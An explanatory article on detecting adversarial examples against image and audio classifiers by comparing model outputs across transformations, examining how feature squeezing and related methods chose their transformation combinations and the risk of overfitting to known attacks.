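# Choosing combinations of input transformations by how well they detect known adversarial examples, and the risk of overfitting that choice

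## How does comparing a model's answers before and after a transformation reveal an attack?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The classic case is a photograph with a faint added pattern that looks the same to people, but that an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes) now puts in a different class. Defenders can try to harden the model against such inputs, or they can leave the model unchanged and try to detect the inputs as they arrive.

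One family of detectors catches adversarial examples by running the model on the original input and on at least one copy that has been blurred, rounded, rotated or otherwise changed. Ordinary inputs usually get similar answers each time. Adversarial examples often don't, because blurring or rounding disrupts the delicate alteration that fooled the model. If the answers differ by enough, the detector flags the input. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) built a simple and much-discussed detector of this kind in *Feature Squeezing*. A transformation is a change that the detector makes to the input (Xu and colleagues call it a squeezer), and a combination is the set of transformations that one detector uses, with their settings.

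### How attacks alter an image

Tiny changes can fool a model because an image has so many pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n values shifts by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the total, the total rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each shifts by 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and the weights average 0.01 in size, the total rises by about 5.9. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and with weights of similar size they typically move the total by only ε·m·√n, or about 0.015. Coordinated shifts therefore move the total nearly 400 times as far as random ones, so a transformation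 that breaks the coordination can remove most of the effect. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

Attackers also have to keep the change small, and researchers usually measure its size in one of three ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two images, which reflects the total size of the change. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. Attacks based on different measures can change an image in very different ways. Xu and colleagues ran attacks of each kind on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. One of their L∞ attacks changed 99.7% of the pixels, but by at most about 1.6% of the brightness range, while one of their L0 attacks changed about 2% of the pixels, some of them by around 65%.

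Three common attacks in this literature limit the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any pixel, to a value ε. They use the gradient to find which direction to change each pixel to increase the model's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), takes many smaller steps and clips the image after each one so that no pixel changes by more than ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made standard, does the same from a random starting point near the original image. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues note in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) that the designers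 of the PGD attack count BIM as a form of PGD.

DeepFool keeps the L2 distance small. It treats the boundaries between classes as flat, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats until the model's answer changes. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) keeps the L0 distance small by heavily changing only the few pixels that most raise the score of the class the attacker wants.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, added one attack for each distance, now usually written CW2, CW∞ and CW0. CW2 minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that falls to zero once the model assigns the input to the attacker's chosen class. Another setting makes the attack search for wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence, so "the CW2 attack" refers to a range of attacks. CW∞ limits how much any pixel can change and lowers that limit until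 it finds no solution. CW0 runs CW2 repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that mattered least, until CW2 fails.

### What each transformation undoes

A useful transformation must change the model's answer on adversarial examples but not on ordinary images, according to Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*. These requirements conflict because any transformation strong enough to remove every perturbation also destroys the image.

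Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to fewer levels. Reducing a pixel to i bits means multiplying its value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 2^i − 1, rounding to a whole number, and dividing by 2^i − 1 again. Four bits leave 16 levels, which are 17 steps apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Rounding therefore usually removes a shift of one or two steps, although a pixel close to a rounding boundary can jump a whole level. One bit leaves only black and white, which suits the handwritten digits in MNIST because nearly all their pixels are already black or white. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, it still rounds to black. Xu and colleagues found that 1-bit rounding raised the model's accuracy on CW∞ examples from 0% to 100%. Accuracy on CW0 examples stayed at 0%, because that attack changes a few pixels enough to cross the cutoff, and rounding doesn't restore them.

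Median smoothing has the opposite strength. It replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated bright or dark dots, like those L0 attacks leave, and preserves the edges of objects fairly well. Non-local means finds similar patches elsewhere in the image and averages them, so that noise cancels and repeated structure remains. Its settings are written as three numbers, so "11-3-4" means a search window 11 pixels wide, patches 3 pixels wide and a filter strength of 4.

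The table shows the percentage accuracy that Xu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with and without these transformations. Each attack column is based on 100 starting images, and the CW and JSMA attacks targeted the next class in the list.

| Transformation | FGSM | BIM | CW∞ | DeepFool | CW2 | CW0 | JSMA | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94.84 |
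| 4-bit depth | 21 | 29 | 69 | 72 | 84 | 7 | 23 | 93.11 |
| Median, 2×2 window | 38 | 56 | 84 | 83 | 87 | 88 | 84 | 89.29 |
| Non-local means, 11-3-4 | 27 | 46 | 80 | 76 | 84 | 11 | 44 | 91.18 |

Median smoothing does best against every attack here, but it also does the most damage to ordinary images. None of the three transformations gets accuracy above 38% against FGSM, even though it is the crudest of the seven attacks. Xu and colleagues suspect that this is because FGSM and BIM make larger changes, whereas their transformations suit small ones. Rounding and non-local means do even worse against CW0 than against FGSM, but median smoothing raises accuracy on CW0 to 88%.

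Kurakin and colleagues had already seen something similar on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured the share of adversarial images that the model classified correctly again after a transformation. With blur, added noise or JPEG compression, this share could reach 80–90% for iterative attacks, but never 100%. FGSM images most often stayed misclassified. With changes of brightness or contrast, the share was below 5% for FGSM and BIM images.

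JPEG compression discards fine detail, which is where many perturbations sit. Added noise can push an example across a nearby class boundary, and attacks that look for the smallest possible change tend to produce examples close to one. Noise doesn't subtract the perturbation, and as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, random shifts that average zero have, on average, no effect on a linear model's total. Rotation and shifting barely change the pixel values but move them to new positions, and the attacker computed each pixel's change for its old position. A perturbation is more likely to survive all of these transformations if it is large or smooth, or if it puts the example well inside the wrong class.

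### Turning two answers into an alarm

An image classifier's answer is a list of probabilities, one for each class, that add up to 1. Xu and colleagues use the L1 distance between two such lists as their disagreement score. To calculate it, they take the difference in probability for each class, ignore its sign, and add up the results.

In this invented example, a model classifies pictures as cat, dog or truck, and an attacker has altered a picture of a cat. The model gives the altered picture probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, so it answers "dog". After median smoothing, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. They have changed by 0.75, 0.75 and 0, which add up to a score of 1.50. An unaltered cat picture might go from 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03 to 0.88, 0.08 and 0.04, for a score of 0.08. The maximum score is 2, which occurs when the model is certain of one class before the transformation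 and of another after it. The score also rises when the probabilities change but the top answer stays the same. If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.99 to 0.55 and that of "cat" rises by the same amount, the model still answers "dog", but the score is 0.88.

Liu and colleagues use a different measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which weights the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities for each class and has no upper limit.

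A joint detector has to merge the scores from several transformations into one. Xu and colleagues take the largest. If rounding gives 0.10 and median smoothing gives 1.50, the joint score is 1.50, so one effective transformation is enough to produce a high score. The drawback is that an ordinary image also gets its score from whichever transformation changed the model's answer most.

The detector then needs a threshold. Xu and colleagues set theirs using only legitimate images, at a value that no more than 5% of those images exceed. This makes 5% the target for the false positive rate, the share of legitimate inputs that raise an alarm. The threshold depends heavily on how much the transformation damages ordinary images. For 1-bit rounding on MNIST it was 0.0005. For 1-bit rounding on CIFAR-10, where reducing each colour channel to two levels ruins the picture, it was 1.9997 out of a possible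 2, and the resulting detector caught 1.3% of the successful attacks. Because the threshold is estimated from a sample, the false positive rate on other images can exceed the target. On ImageNet, the best joint detector raised false alarms on 8.33% of the legitimate images that Xu and colleagues had held back for validation.

The detection rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that raise an alarm. Xu and colleagues separately count attempts that don't fool the model. A detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Xu and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 detector caught 84.53% of successful examples with a false positive rate of 4.93%. When they raised the threshold to reduce the false positive rate to 1.28%, it caught 61.88%.

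Two other measures combine both kinds of error into one number. One is F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision, which is the share of alarms that are real attacks. F1 depends on how common attacks are in the test. Suppose a detector catches 85% of attacks and has a 5% false positive rate. On 100 adversarial and 100 legitimate inputs, its F1 is 0.89. On 100 adversarial and 10,000 legitimate inputs, the same detector raises 500 false alarms and its F1 drops to 0.25.

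ROC-AUC avoids that problem. It is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate input (counting ties as half), so 0.5 is chance performance and 1 is perfect separation. But it averages over thresholds that nobody would use, including those that produce too many false alarms.

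### Who is attacking, and what the defender has to choose

The attack results so far all involve a static attacker, who does not take the detector into account. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the attack to evade it. This is harder because the altered image must fool the model and also keep the disagreement score below the threshold. It may still be possible, since *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) presented a method for building examples that keep working across a range of transformations.

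Even a static attacker may produce examples that survive the transformations. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested an attack designed to resist only Gaussian noise and found that its examples were also more resistant to rotation, blur and JPEG compression. Adding a second and a third transformation may therefore improve detection less than expected, because an example that gets past one has a better chance of getting past the others.

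A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has good reason to use several transformations. Liu and colleagues found no single transformation that reliably detected every attack they tried. The defender must then choose the transformations, their parameters, and a rule for merging their scores. With five transformations and three settings for each, there are already 1,023 combinations that use at most one setting per transformation.

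Xu and colleagues criticise detectors that learn from adversarial examples as prone to overfitting the attacks that supplied them, and they stress, correctly, that their own threshold depends only on legitimate images. But the choice of combination depends on adversarial examples if the designer picks the one that catches the most examples from known attacks. That combination may have scored best only because of the particular images used for the comparison, in which case its measured detection rate is too high even for those same attacks. Or it may exploit some trait of the known attacks, such as the isolated dots of an L0 attack, that the next attack will lack. Testing on more images from the same attacks reduces the first risk but not the second.

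## How did feature squeezing choose its combinations?

Xu and colleagues chose their combinations by running a range of attacks, counting how many of the resulting examples each candidate detector caught, and keeping the one that caught the most. They developed this procedure over several papers in 2017 and 2018, and the transformations they favoured changed as they added attacks.

### From two attacks to eleven

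In the first version of their work, Xu and colleagues tested bit-depth reduction and median smoothing against two attacks, FGSM and JSMA. They reported a detection accuracy of 98.73%.

Xu, Evans and Qi then addressed the three attacks from Carlini and Wagner in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017). They used only median smoothing with a 2×2 window, because preliminary results had shown that it was almost always the best transformation against those attacks. They were therefore already using known attacks to choose the transformation, although informally.

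To test this detector, they made six adversarial versions of each of 1,000 images, added 6,000 legitimate images, and used half of the combined set to choose the threshold. They picked the threshold that classified the most images correctly, so it depended on the adversarial examples as well as the legitimate images. On the other half, the MNIST detector caught 99.33% of the adversarial examples and raised false alarms on 1.73% of the legitimate images. The CIFAR-10 detector caught 95.27% but raised false alarms on 20.27%.

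A 20% false alarm rate on legitimate images is far too high for a system that sees mostly legitimate images. For this reason, Xu and colleagues replaced the accuracy rule in the next version with the 5% rule, which uses only legitimate images. Known attacks still influenced which transformations they chose, and they now had many more options.

That version appeared as a workshop paper in 2017 and then, with revised figures, at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2018. It added non-local means to the transformations and ImageNet to the datasets, and it covered eleven attack variants. Three of these (FGSM, BIM and DeepFool) succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. Xu and colleagues produced the other eight by running four targeted attacks (JSMA, CW∞, CW2 and CW0) twice each, once aiming for the next class in the list and once for the class with the lowest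 predicted probability.

### The examples behind the comparison

For each dataset, Xu and colleagues took the first 100 test images that the model classified correctly and ran every attack on them. They kept the number small because some attacks are slow. The slowest version of CW0 took about 979 seconds per ImageNet image on their computer, or about 27 hours for 100.

The feature squeezing paper left out DeepFool on MNIST because the attack made the digits unrecognisable, and JSMA on ImageNet because it needed more memory than was available. That left ten attack variants on MNIST, eleven on CIFAR-10 and nine on ImageNet. The paper added one legitimate image for each adversarial one, which gave 2,000, 2,200 and 1,800 examples. It then split each set at random, using one half to set thresholds and the other to measure detection.

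All the adversarial examples for a dataset came from the same 100 images, so they are not independent. An image of an object that the model easily confuses with something else can produce eleven similar successes or eleven similar failures. The roughly 550 adversarial examples in the second half of the CIFAR-10 data are therefore weaker evidence about a combination than 550 examples from different images would be.

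The attack settings also limited what the comparison could show. The workshop version by Xu and colleagues lists only one strength for each attack on each dataset. FGSM, for example, had an ε of 0.3 on MNIST and about 0.016 on CIFAR-10, as fractions of the brightness range. Where possible, they chose settings that made the model confident in its wrong answers, because they expected a defender to reject low-confidence examples easily. This was a sensible way to make the attacks harder, but a combination that performs best at these settings might not do so at others.

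### From single transformations to combinations

Xu and colleagues began with detectors that use one transformation. On the colour datasets they compared eleven: rounding to bit depths from 1 to 5, median smoothing with 2×2 and 3×3 windows, and four versions of non-local means. On MNIST they compared 1-bit and 2-bit rounding and the two median filters. They didn't use non-local means there because it is hard to find similar patches in pictures of digits.

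For each detector, *Feature Squeezing* set a threshold on the legitimate images in the first half of the data and counted how many successful adversarial examples in the second half scored above it. The best single transformation caught 90.3% on MNIST, 83.6% on CIFAR-10 and 81.6% on ImageNet.

"Feature Squeezing" also reports figures for the alternative of matching each attack with the transformation that detected it best, but calls this case unrealistically optimistic because the defender would have to know the attack.

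Xu and colleagues used the highest score from any single transformation as the joint score because they assumed that different transformations would work against different perturbations, and that the effective one would produce the highest score. Averaging would dilute that score. For example, scores of 1.8, 0.1 and 0.1 from three transformations have a maximum of 1.8 but an average of only 0.67.

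They compared this joint score with one threshold shared by all the transformations, which they again set on the legitimate images in the first half. They tried "several combinations" with different settings and kept the one with the best detection results across all the attacks. These were the winners:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning combination | 1-bit depth; 2×2 median | 5-bit depth; 2×2 median; non-local means 13-3-2 | 5-bit depth; 2×2 median; non-local means 11-3-4 |
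| Shared threshold | 0.0029 | 1.1402 | 1.2128 |
| Detection rate | 98.15% | 84.53% | 85.94% |
| False positive rate | 3.98% | 4.93% | 8.33% |
| Best single transformation | 1-bit depth | 2×2 median | 2×2 median |
| Its detection rate | 90.3% | 83.6% | 81.6% |

The improvement over the best single transformation varies a lot between datasets. Based on counts calculated from the published percentages, the MNIST combination caught 34 more of the 433 examples than 1-bit rounding did. The ImageNet combination caught 19 more of 434 than median smoothing did. The CIFAR-10 combination caught only five more of 543, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

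On ImageNet, the combination's false positive rate exceeded its 5% target, so part of its lead may come from a threshold that was too low. The workshop figures from Xu and colleagues are consistent with this. With a higher threshold of 1.2476, the same three transformations had a false positive rate of 4.70% and caught 85.24% of successful adversarial examples, while median smoothing alone caught 84.05%. That lead is about one percentage point, compared with about four in the NDSS version.

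### Why the best individual transformations may not make the best team

On MNIST, it worked to combine the bit depth, median filter and version of non-local means that each did best alone, but on both colour datasets Xu and colleagues found other combinations that did better. On ImageNet, 3-bit rounding alone detected 75.1% of successful adversarial examples and 5-bit rounding only 60.6%, yet the best combination includes 5-bit rounding.

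Part of the explanation lies in the shared threshold. Suppose that a detector uses K transformations, which give a legitimate image x the scores s₁(x), …, s_K(x). The joint score is

M(x) = max(s₁(x), …, s_K(x)).

Let t_k be the lowest threshold that no more than 5% of the legitimate images exceed when the detector uses transformation k alone. Let T be the corresponding threshold for the joint score. If M(x) is at most T, then every individual score for that image is at most T too. This holds for at least 95% of the images, so T meets the 5% target for each transformation separately, and no t_k can be higher than T. Therefore

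T ≥ max(t₁, …, t_K).

The shared threshold is at least as high as the highest individual threshold on the same images, and adding a transformation can raise it but never lower it.

How far T rises above that minimum depends on whether the transformations disturb the same legitimate images. In an invented set of 20 legitimate images, the 5% target allows one to exceed the threshold. With median smoothing, a picture of a bird scores 1.6, a picture of a car scores 0.9, and the rest score lower, so the threshold for median smoothing alone is 0.9. With rounding, a picture of a frog scores 1.4 and no other image scores above 0.5, so the threshold for rounding alone is 0.5.

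In the joint detector, the bird scores 1.6 and the frog 1.4. Only one may exceed the threshold T, so T has to be 1.4. The joint detector therefore misses an adversarial example that scores 1.2 after median smoothing and 0.3 after rounding, which the median detector would have caught. If the bird, not the frog, had scored 1.4 after rounding, T would have stayed at 0.9 and the joint detector would have caught the example too.

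On ImageNet, the individual thresholds were 0.3528 for 5-bit rounding, 1.1472 for median smoothing and 1.0387 for non-local means 11-3-4. The shared threshold of 1.2128 is slightly above the highest of these. 3-bit rounding changes the model's answers on ordinary pictures much more, so its individual threshold was 1.4417. Replacing 5-bit with 3-bit rounding would have raised the shared threshold to at least that value. The detector would then have missed any adversarial example whose highest score after median smoothing or non-local means fell between the old and new shared thresholds, unless its score after 3-bit rounding exceeded the new one.

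The same argument is inconclusive on CIFAR-10. Used alone, the best bit depth was 4-bit, with a detection rate of 44.6%, and the best version of non-local means was 11-3-4, with 55.1%. The winning combination instead uses 5-bit rounding (30.9% alone) and non-local means 13-3-2 (49.0% alone). But the thresholds for 4-bit rounding and non-local means 11-3-4 were 0.7930 and 0.7537, well below the 1.1296 for median smoothing. Either combination would include median smoothing, so its shared threshold must be at least 1.1296.

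The gentler pair may still have won by disturbing fewer of the legitimate images that median smoothing left alone. With that pair, the shared threshold was 1.1402, only about 0.01 above the threshold for median smoothing. The win could also have been luck, since the winning combination beat median smoothing by only five examples. Xu and colleagues published no results for the losing combinations, so the winner's lead over them is unknown.

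Individual detection rates are also a poor guide to what a transformation adds to a combination. When 5-bit rounding was used alone on CIFAR-10, an example needed a score above 0.3301 to be flagged. In the combination it needs a score above 1.1402, so 5-bit rounding catches no more than it did alone, and median smoothing may catch many of the same examples. A transformation's contribution is the number of examples it catches that the others would miss, minus the number the combination loses because of the higher threshold.

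On MNIST, 1-bit rounding and median smoothing complemented each other well, because median smoothing catches many of the CW0 examples that 1-bit rounding misses. Their shared threshold was 0.0029, the same to four decimal places as the threshold for median smoothing alone, so adding 1-bit rounding barely weakened median smoothing's ability to detect adversarial examples.

Xu and colleagues used one threshold for simplicity and expected separate thresholds to work better. With its own threshold, 5-bit rounding could raise an alarm at a much lower score. But the designer would have to make each threshold stricter, because three transformations that each raise false alarms on 5% of legitimate images could together raise them on as many as 15%. Limiting each transformation to a third of 5% would keep the total within 5% on the images used to set the thresholds. Other ways of dividing the 5% might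 detect more attacks, but choosing among them by detection rate would add another decision that depends on the known attacks.

### How many combinations did they try, and on which examples?

Neither the NDSS paper nor the workshop version gives the number of combinations that "several" refers to, and neither does the documentation of EvadeML-Zoo, the software that Xu and colleagues released with their work. Users enter the transformations they want and a target false positive rate, and the documentation describes no automatic search. Its example command names 1-bit rounding and 2×2 median smoothing, the pair that performed best on MNIST.

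The settings that Xu and colleagues tested individually roughly limit how many combinations they could have tried. If a combination uses at least two types of transformation and at most one setting of each, the four MNIST settings allow only four combinations. The eleven settings on each colour dataset allow 78, of which 40 use all three types. Xu and colleagues must have tried at least two combinations on each colour dataset, because they compared the one that performed best with one made up of the best transformation of each type. "Several" suggests they tried far fewer than 78, but the true number matters because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

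The examples used to pick the winning combination also matter. Xu and colleagues describe splitting the data into two halves, with no third set, and their NDSS slides give the same division. EvadeML-Zoo likewise has an option to split the data into a training set and a test set, but none for a further set. From the published description, Xu and colleagues appear to have used the second half both to choose the winning combination and to measure its detection rate.

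Xu and colleagues could have avoided this without making any new examples. They could have chosen the combination using the adversarial examples in the first half, which they hadn't used to set the thresholds, and kept the second half for a single measurement of the chosen combination. Nothing in their description suggests that they did.

That would have removed much of the effect of luck, although the two halves would still have come from the same photographs. The choice would also still have depended on the known attacks.

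### How the known attacks shaped the choice

The choice also depended on how many variants of each attack were included. Xu and colleagues don't define "best detection results" precisely, but the detection rate they report for each winning combination pools all the successful adversarial examples. If they ranked combinations by that rate, Carlini and Wagner's attacks had the most influence. On CIFAR-10, these attacks account for six of the eleven variants and, working back from the published rates, 301 of the 543 successful examples, compared with 48 for FGSM. On ImageNet, they account for 294 of the 434 successful examples.

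On CIFAR-10, detecting an extra tenth of the Carlini and Wagner examples therefore raises the overall detection rate about six times as much as detecting an extra tenth of the FGSM examples. A designer who weighted each attack method equally, or who maximized the detection rate on the attack detected least often, might have chosen a different combination.

A different target false positive rate could also have changed the choice. Xu and colleagues chose their MNIST combination with a 5% target in mind. To compare it with MagNet, a rival detector that learns its own image filter, they kept the combination and raised its threshold until both detectors had a false positive rate of 0.40%. Their detection rate fell from 98.15% to 78.75%, while MagNet's was 95.61%. A different combination might have done better at 0.40%, because the threshold then depends on the few legitimate images that a transformation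 disturbs most.

Xu and colleagues criticise trained detectors for overfitting, but their own detector has the same weakness in a milder form. The trained detectors they criticise are neural networks with many adjustable weights, so they can pick up many quirks of their training attacks. Choosing among at most 78 combinations of standard image filters leaves much less room for overfitting, but it still leaves some. Xu and colleagues had also chosen the filters and their settings knowing how earlier attacks behaved.

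Xu and colleagues used several transformations because an operator is unlikely to know which attack will come, and they presented joint detection as necessary for catching unknown attacks. Choosing one combination for all eleven attack variants partly addresses that problem, because the operator no longer has to guess which of the eleven an attacker will use. That benefit doesn't extend to attacks outside the eleven. Apart from an adaptive attack on the combination chosen for MNIST, they tested their chosen combinations only on the attacks they had used to choose them.

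## What other methods search for or learn a combination?

Xu and colleagues compared a modest number of combinations by hand. Other researchers have used algorithms to make more of the choices. An algorithm may pick the transformations and their order, learn a weight for each score, or set the number of votes needed to raise an alarm. All of these researchers tune their detectors on examples from known attacks, but they differ in how much of the detector's design they base on those examples.

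### Genetic search over sequences

Gupta, Akhtar and Dasgupta (2020), in *Determining Sequence of Image Processing Technique (IPT) to Detect Adversarial Attacks*, searched for the best sequence of image operations for detecting each attack. They apply several operations in a row to the same copy of the input, so the order matters and an operation can appear more than once, whereas feature squeezing applies each transformation to a fresh copy.

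Their detector also doesn't use the model's outputs. It subtracts the processed image from the original, pixel by pixel, and measures the resulting difference image. This should work if some operations change adversarial images by a different amount than clean ones. For instance, edge-preserving smoothing should leave a clean handwritten digit mostly unchanged but remove the specks that an attack scatters around a digit, so the attacked digit should produce a stronger difference image.

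The search represents each sequence as a string of bits. On MNIST, 01 stands for adaptive smoothing and 10 for bilateral smoothing (two kinds of blur that preserve edges), 11 for adding noise, and 00 for doing nothing, so 111100 means "add noise twice". On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the codes have three bits, which allows for thinning, pixelation, blurring and sharpening.

A genetic algorithm starts with a population of such strings. In each round it applies every sequence to adversarial and clean images, scores each sequence's fitness, and discards the worse half. It refills the population by crossover, cutting two surviving strings at the same two places and swapping the middle pieces. For example, cutting 111100 and 011011 after the second and fourth bits produces 111000 and 011111. It also flips bits at random with a probability of 5%, which can turn added noise (11) into bilateral smoothing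 (10). After a set number of rounds it returns the fittest string.

The fitness score measures how well a sequence separates the two groups of difference images. One component is

F = (H_a − H_c)²,

where H_a and H_c are the average histogram values of the adversarial and clean difference images. Four other components compare the histograms in different ways. None of the five is the detection rate, and the one above ignores how much images vary within each group. Suppose that one sequence gives clean images a value of about 50 and adversarial images about 60, with every image within 2 of its group's average. That sequence separates the groups perfectly and has an F of 100. Another sequence gives averages of 50 and 70, but individual images stray by up to 30 in either direction. The groups now overlap heavily, yet F is 400.

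Gupta and colleagues generated at least 250 adversarial examples for each attack. They used 75% for the search, with an equal number of clean images, and kept 25% for testing. They discarded examples that no longer fooled the model after conversion to an ordinary image file, which happened often with subtle attacks such as DeepFool. The search also determines the decision rule. In one run against FGSM on MNIST, the best string was 111100, and the adversarial images had average histogram values between 100 and 114. The detector used that range and other distance measures to recognise attacks, and reached an F1 of 0.98 on 500 FGSM images and 500 clean ones. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, set their final thresholds using only legitimate images.

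The winning sequence depended on both the attack and the dataset. The table gives the F1 of each winning sequence and the share of runs in which the search returned it. The table leaves out conversion to greyscale, which Gupta and colleagues fixed in advance.

| Attack | Dataset | Winning sequence | F1 | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | MNIST | Noise, noise | 0.94 | 70% |
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | Sharpen, sharpen, blur, adaptive smoothing | 0.92 | 50% |
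| JSMA | MNIST | Noise, noise, noise | 0.99 | 80% |
| JSMA | CIFAR-10 | Sharpen, adaptive smoothing, sharpen | 0.95 | 30% |
| CW | MNIST | Adaptive smoothing, bilateral smoothing, noise | 0.92 | 40% |
| CW | CIFAR-10 | Sharpen, sharpen, noise, blur | 0.94 | 30% |
| DeepFool | MNIST | Noise, noise, adaptive smoothing | 0.96 | 30% |
| DeepFool | CIFAR-10 | Blur, blur, sharpen, noise | 0.95 | 20% |

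These sequences deserve some caution because Gupta and colleagues published a second list that conflicts with them. In that list, they recommend thinning three times for CW on MNIST, although the two-bit code for MNIST has no thinning operation.

They also overstate the size of the search, counting 24,684,612 possible sequences of up to eight operations chosen from four. That number is 1⁸ + 2⁸ + … + 8⁸, but four operations give 4ⁿ sequences of length n, for a total of 4 + 4² + … + 4⁸ = 87,380. The strings in the MNIST results have six bits, which allows 64 possibilities. Four operations with three-bit codes, as on CIFAR-10, allow 4,096. A computer could test every string in either set, which would guarantee finding the fittest.

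However, the genetic search often returned different winners in different runs. Gupta and colleagues consider this an advantage because a defender could pick one of the winners at random for each input, which they claim would defeat informed attackers.

Gupta and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.96 across four attacks and two datasets, compared with 0.77 for feature squeezing. But the individual scores behind that average are almost identical to those for sequences tuned to each attack separately. Xu and colleagues had rejected tuning to each attack as unrealistically optimistic. When Gupta and colleagues used a single sequence against all their attacks, accuracy was 80%. It rose to 90% with three sequences and 98% with six, but the F1 with six was only 0.90 because each added sequence caused more false alarms.

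### AdvJudge, a network that weighs nine scores

Liu and colleagues kept the transformations fixed and trained a small neural network, AdvJudge, to merge their scores. They had first tested 39 versions of nine types of transformation, one at a time, on ImageNet, using 360 ordinary images and 120 adversarial examples from each of three attacks (CW2, FGSM and BIM). For each version, they used a separate training set to choose the threshold that maximised the detection rate multiplied by the share of ordinary images that passed, so the thresholds too depended on the known attacks.

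The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Transformation | CW2 detected | FGSM detected | BIM detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling by 1.2 | 100 | 75 | 8 | 11 |
| 4-bit depth | 100 | 41 | 9 | 33 |
| Frequency filter, 0.9 | 98 | 84 | 13 | 8 |
| Horizontal flip | 99 | 80 | 41 | 12 |
| Median smoothing | 99 | 77 | 53 | 12 |
| Rotation by 30° | 93 | 83 | 79 | 27 |
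| Minimum filter | 91 | 70 | 90 | 17 |

Scaling by 1.2 caught every CW2 example, so a designer who tested only on CW2 would have good reason to choose it. But it caught only 8% of the BIM examples, a lower share than the 11% of ordinary images it flagged by mistake. The minimum filter, which replaces each pixel with the darkest value nearby, did worst in the table against CW2 and best against BIM.

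BIM is hard to catch because rounding its images changes the model's answer even less than rounding ordinary images does. After 4-bit rounding, the average divergence between the model's two answers was 2.602 for CW2 images, 0.062 for ordinary images and 0.014 for BIM images. The BIM scores were probably so low because the attack had pushed the images far inside the wrong class. A detector that flags only high scores can't use this difference, but a trained network can learn that unusually low scores are suspicious too.

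AdvJudge is a neural network that takes nine scores, one for each type of transformation: Gaussian noise, a maximum filter, 6-bit rounding, a frequency filter, a one-pixel shift, a horizontal flip, a 10° rotation, a shear and a slight enlargement. It passes the scores through four layers of 64 units each and outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.5, it flags the image as adversarial. Liu and colleagues trained it on 1,440 ordinary images and 480 examples from each attack.

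On new images from the same three attacks, AdvJudge had a precision of 92%, a recall (detection rate) of 94% and an F1 of 0.92. Its ROC-AUC was 0.97, compared with 0.90 for the maximum filter. The best single transformations, the maximum filter and the 10° rotation, each had an F1 of 0.83. Liu and colleagues compared AdvJudge only with single transformations, not with a vote or a maximum over the same nine scores, so some of this large improvement may come simply from using nine transformations instead of one.

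They also give no rule for choosing the nine settings. Their 39 versions allow 432,000 sets with one setting per type. If they picked the nine after seeing how each version did on the test images, chance would slightly inflate AdvJudge's result, even though the network never trained on those images.

One of their case studies shows how a learned rule can go wrong. AdvJudge gave a CW2 example an output of only 0.154 and so did not flag it. Yet all nine of its published scores exceed the thresholds that Liu and colleagues had found for each transformation used alone, so any of the nine separate detectors would have flagged it. (The scores for smoothing and the frequency filter are identical in every case study, which suggests a copying error, but the other seven also exceed their thresholds.) According to their analysis of the network, the main reason for the miss was the image's high score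 after added noise, which AdvJudge treated as strong evidence that the image was ordinary. On average, though, Gaussian noise changed the model's outputs about eight times as much on CW2 images as on ordinary ones.

AdvJudge also requires a lot of computation, because the model has to process every input ten times. *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2020) criticised detectors with many transformations for this and used a single random perturbation instead. The method calculates the directions in which an attacker would push the model's internal features for the input, its perturbed copy and a similar ordinary image. A trained classifier then checks whether those directions agree. The average ROC-AUC over five attacks was 0.979 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on ImageNet. This method doesn't require choosing a combination, but its classifier still learns from known attacks.

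### Votes, maximums and decision trees for audio

Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, compared several ways to merge the results of the same six transformations, which the AdvJudge tests did not do. They worked with a model that recognises single spoken words. The attack, from Alzantot and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm to alter a recording until the model recognises it as a different word. Rajaratnam and colleagues made 20 adversarial examples for each of the 90 ways to turn one of ten words into another, or 1,800 in all.

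Four of the transformations compress and then decompress the recording, using MP3, AAC, Speex or Opus. Speex and Opus are designed for speech. The fifth is a band-pass filter, which removes sound above and below the range of the human voice. The sixth shifts the sound between the stereo channels and makes the recording 1% longer. Used alone, each one flags the recording as adversarial if it changes the word the model outputs.

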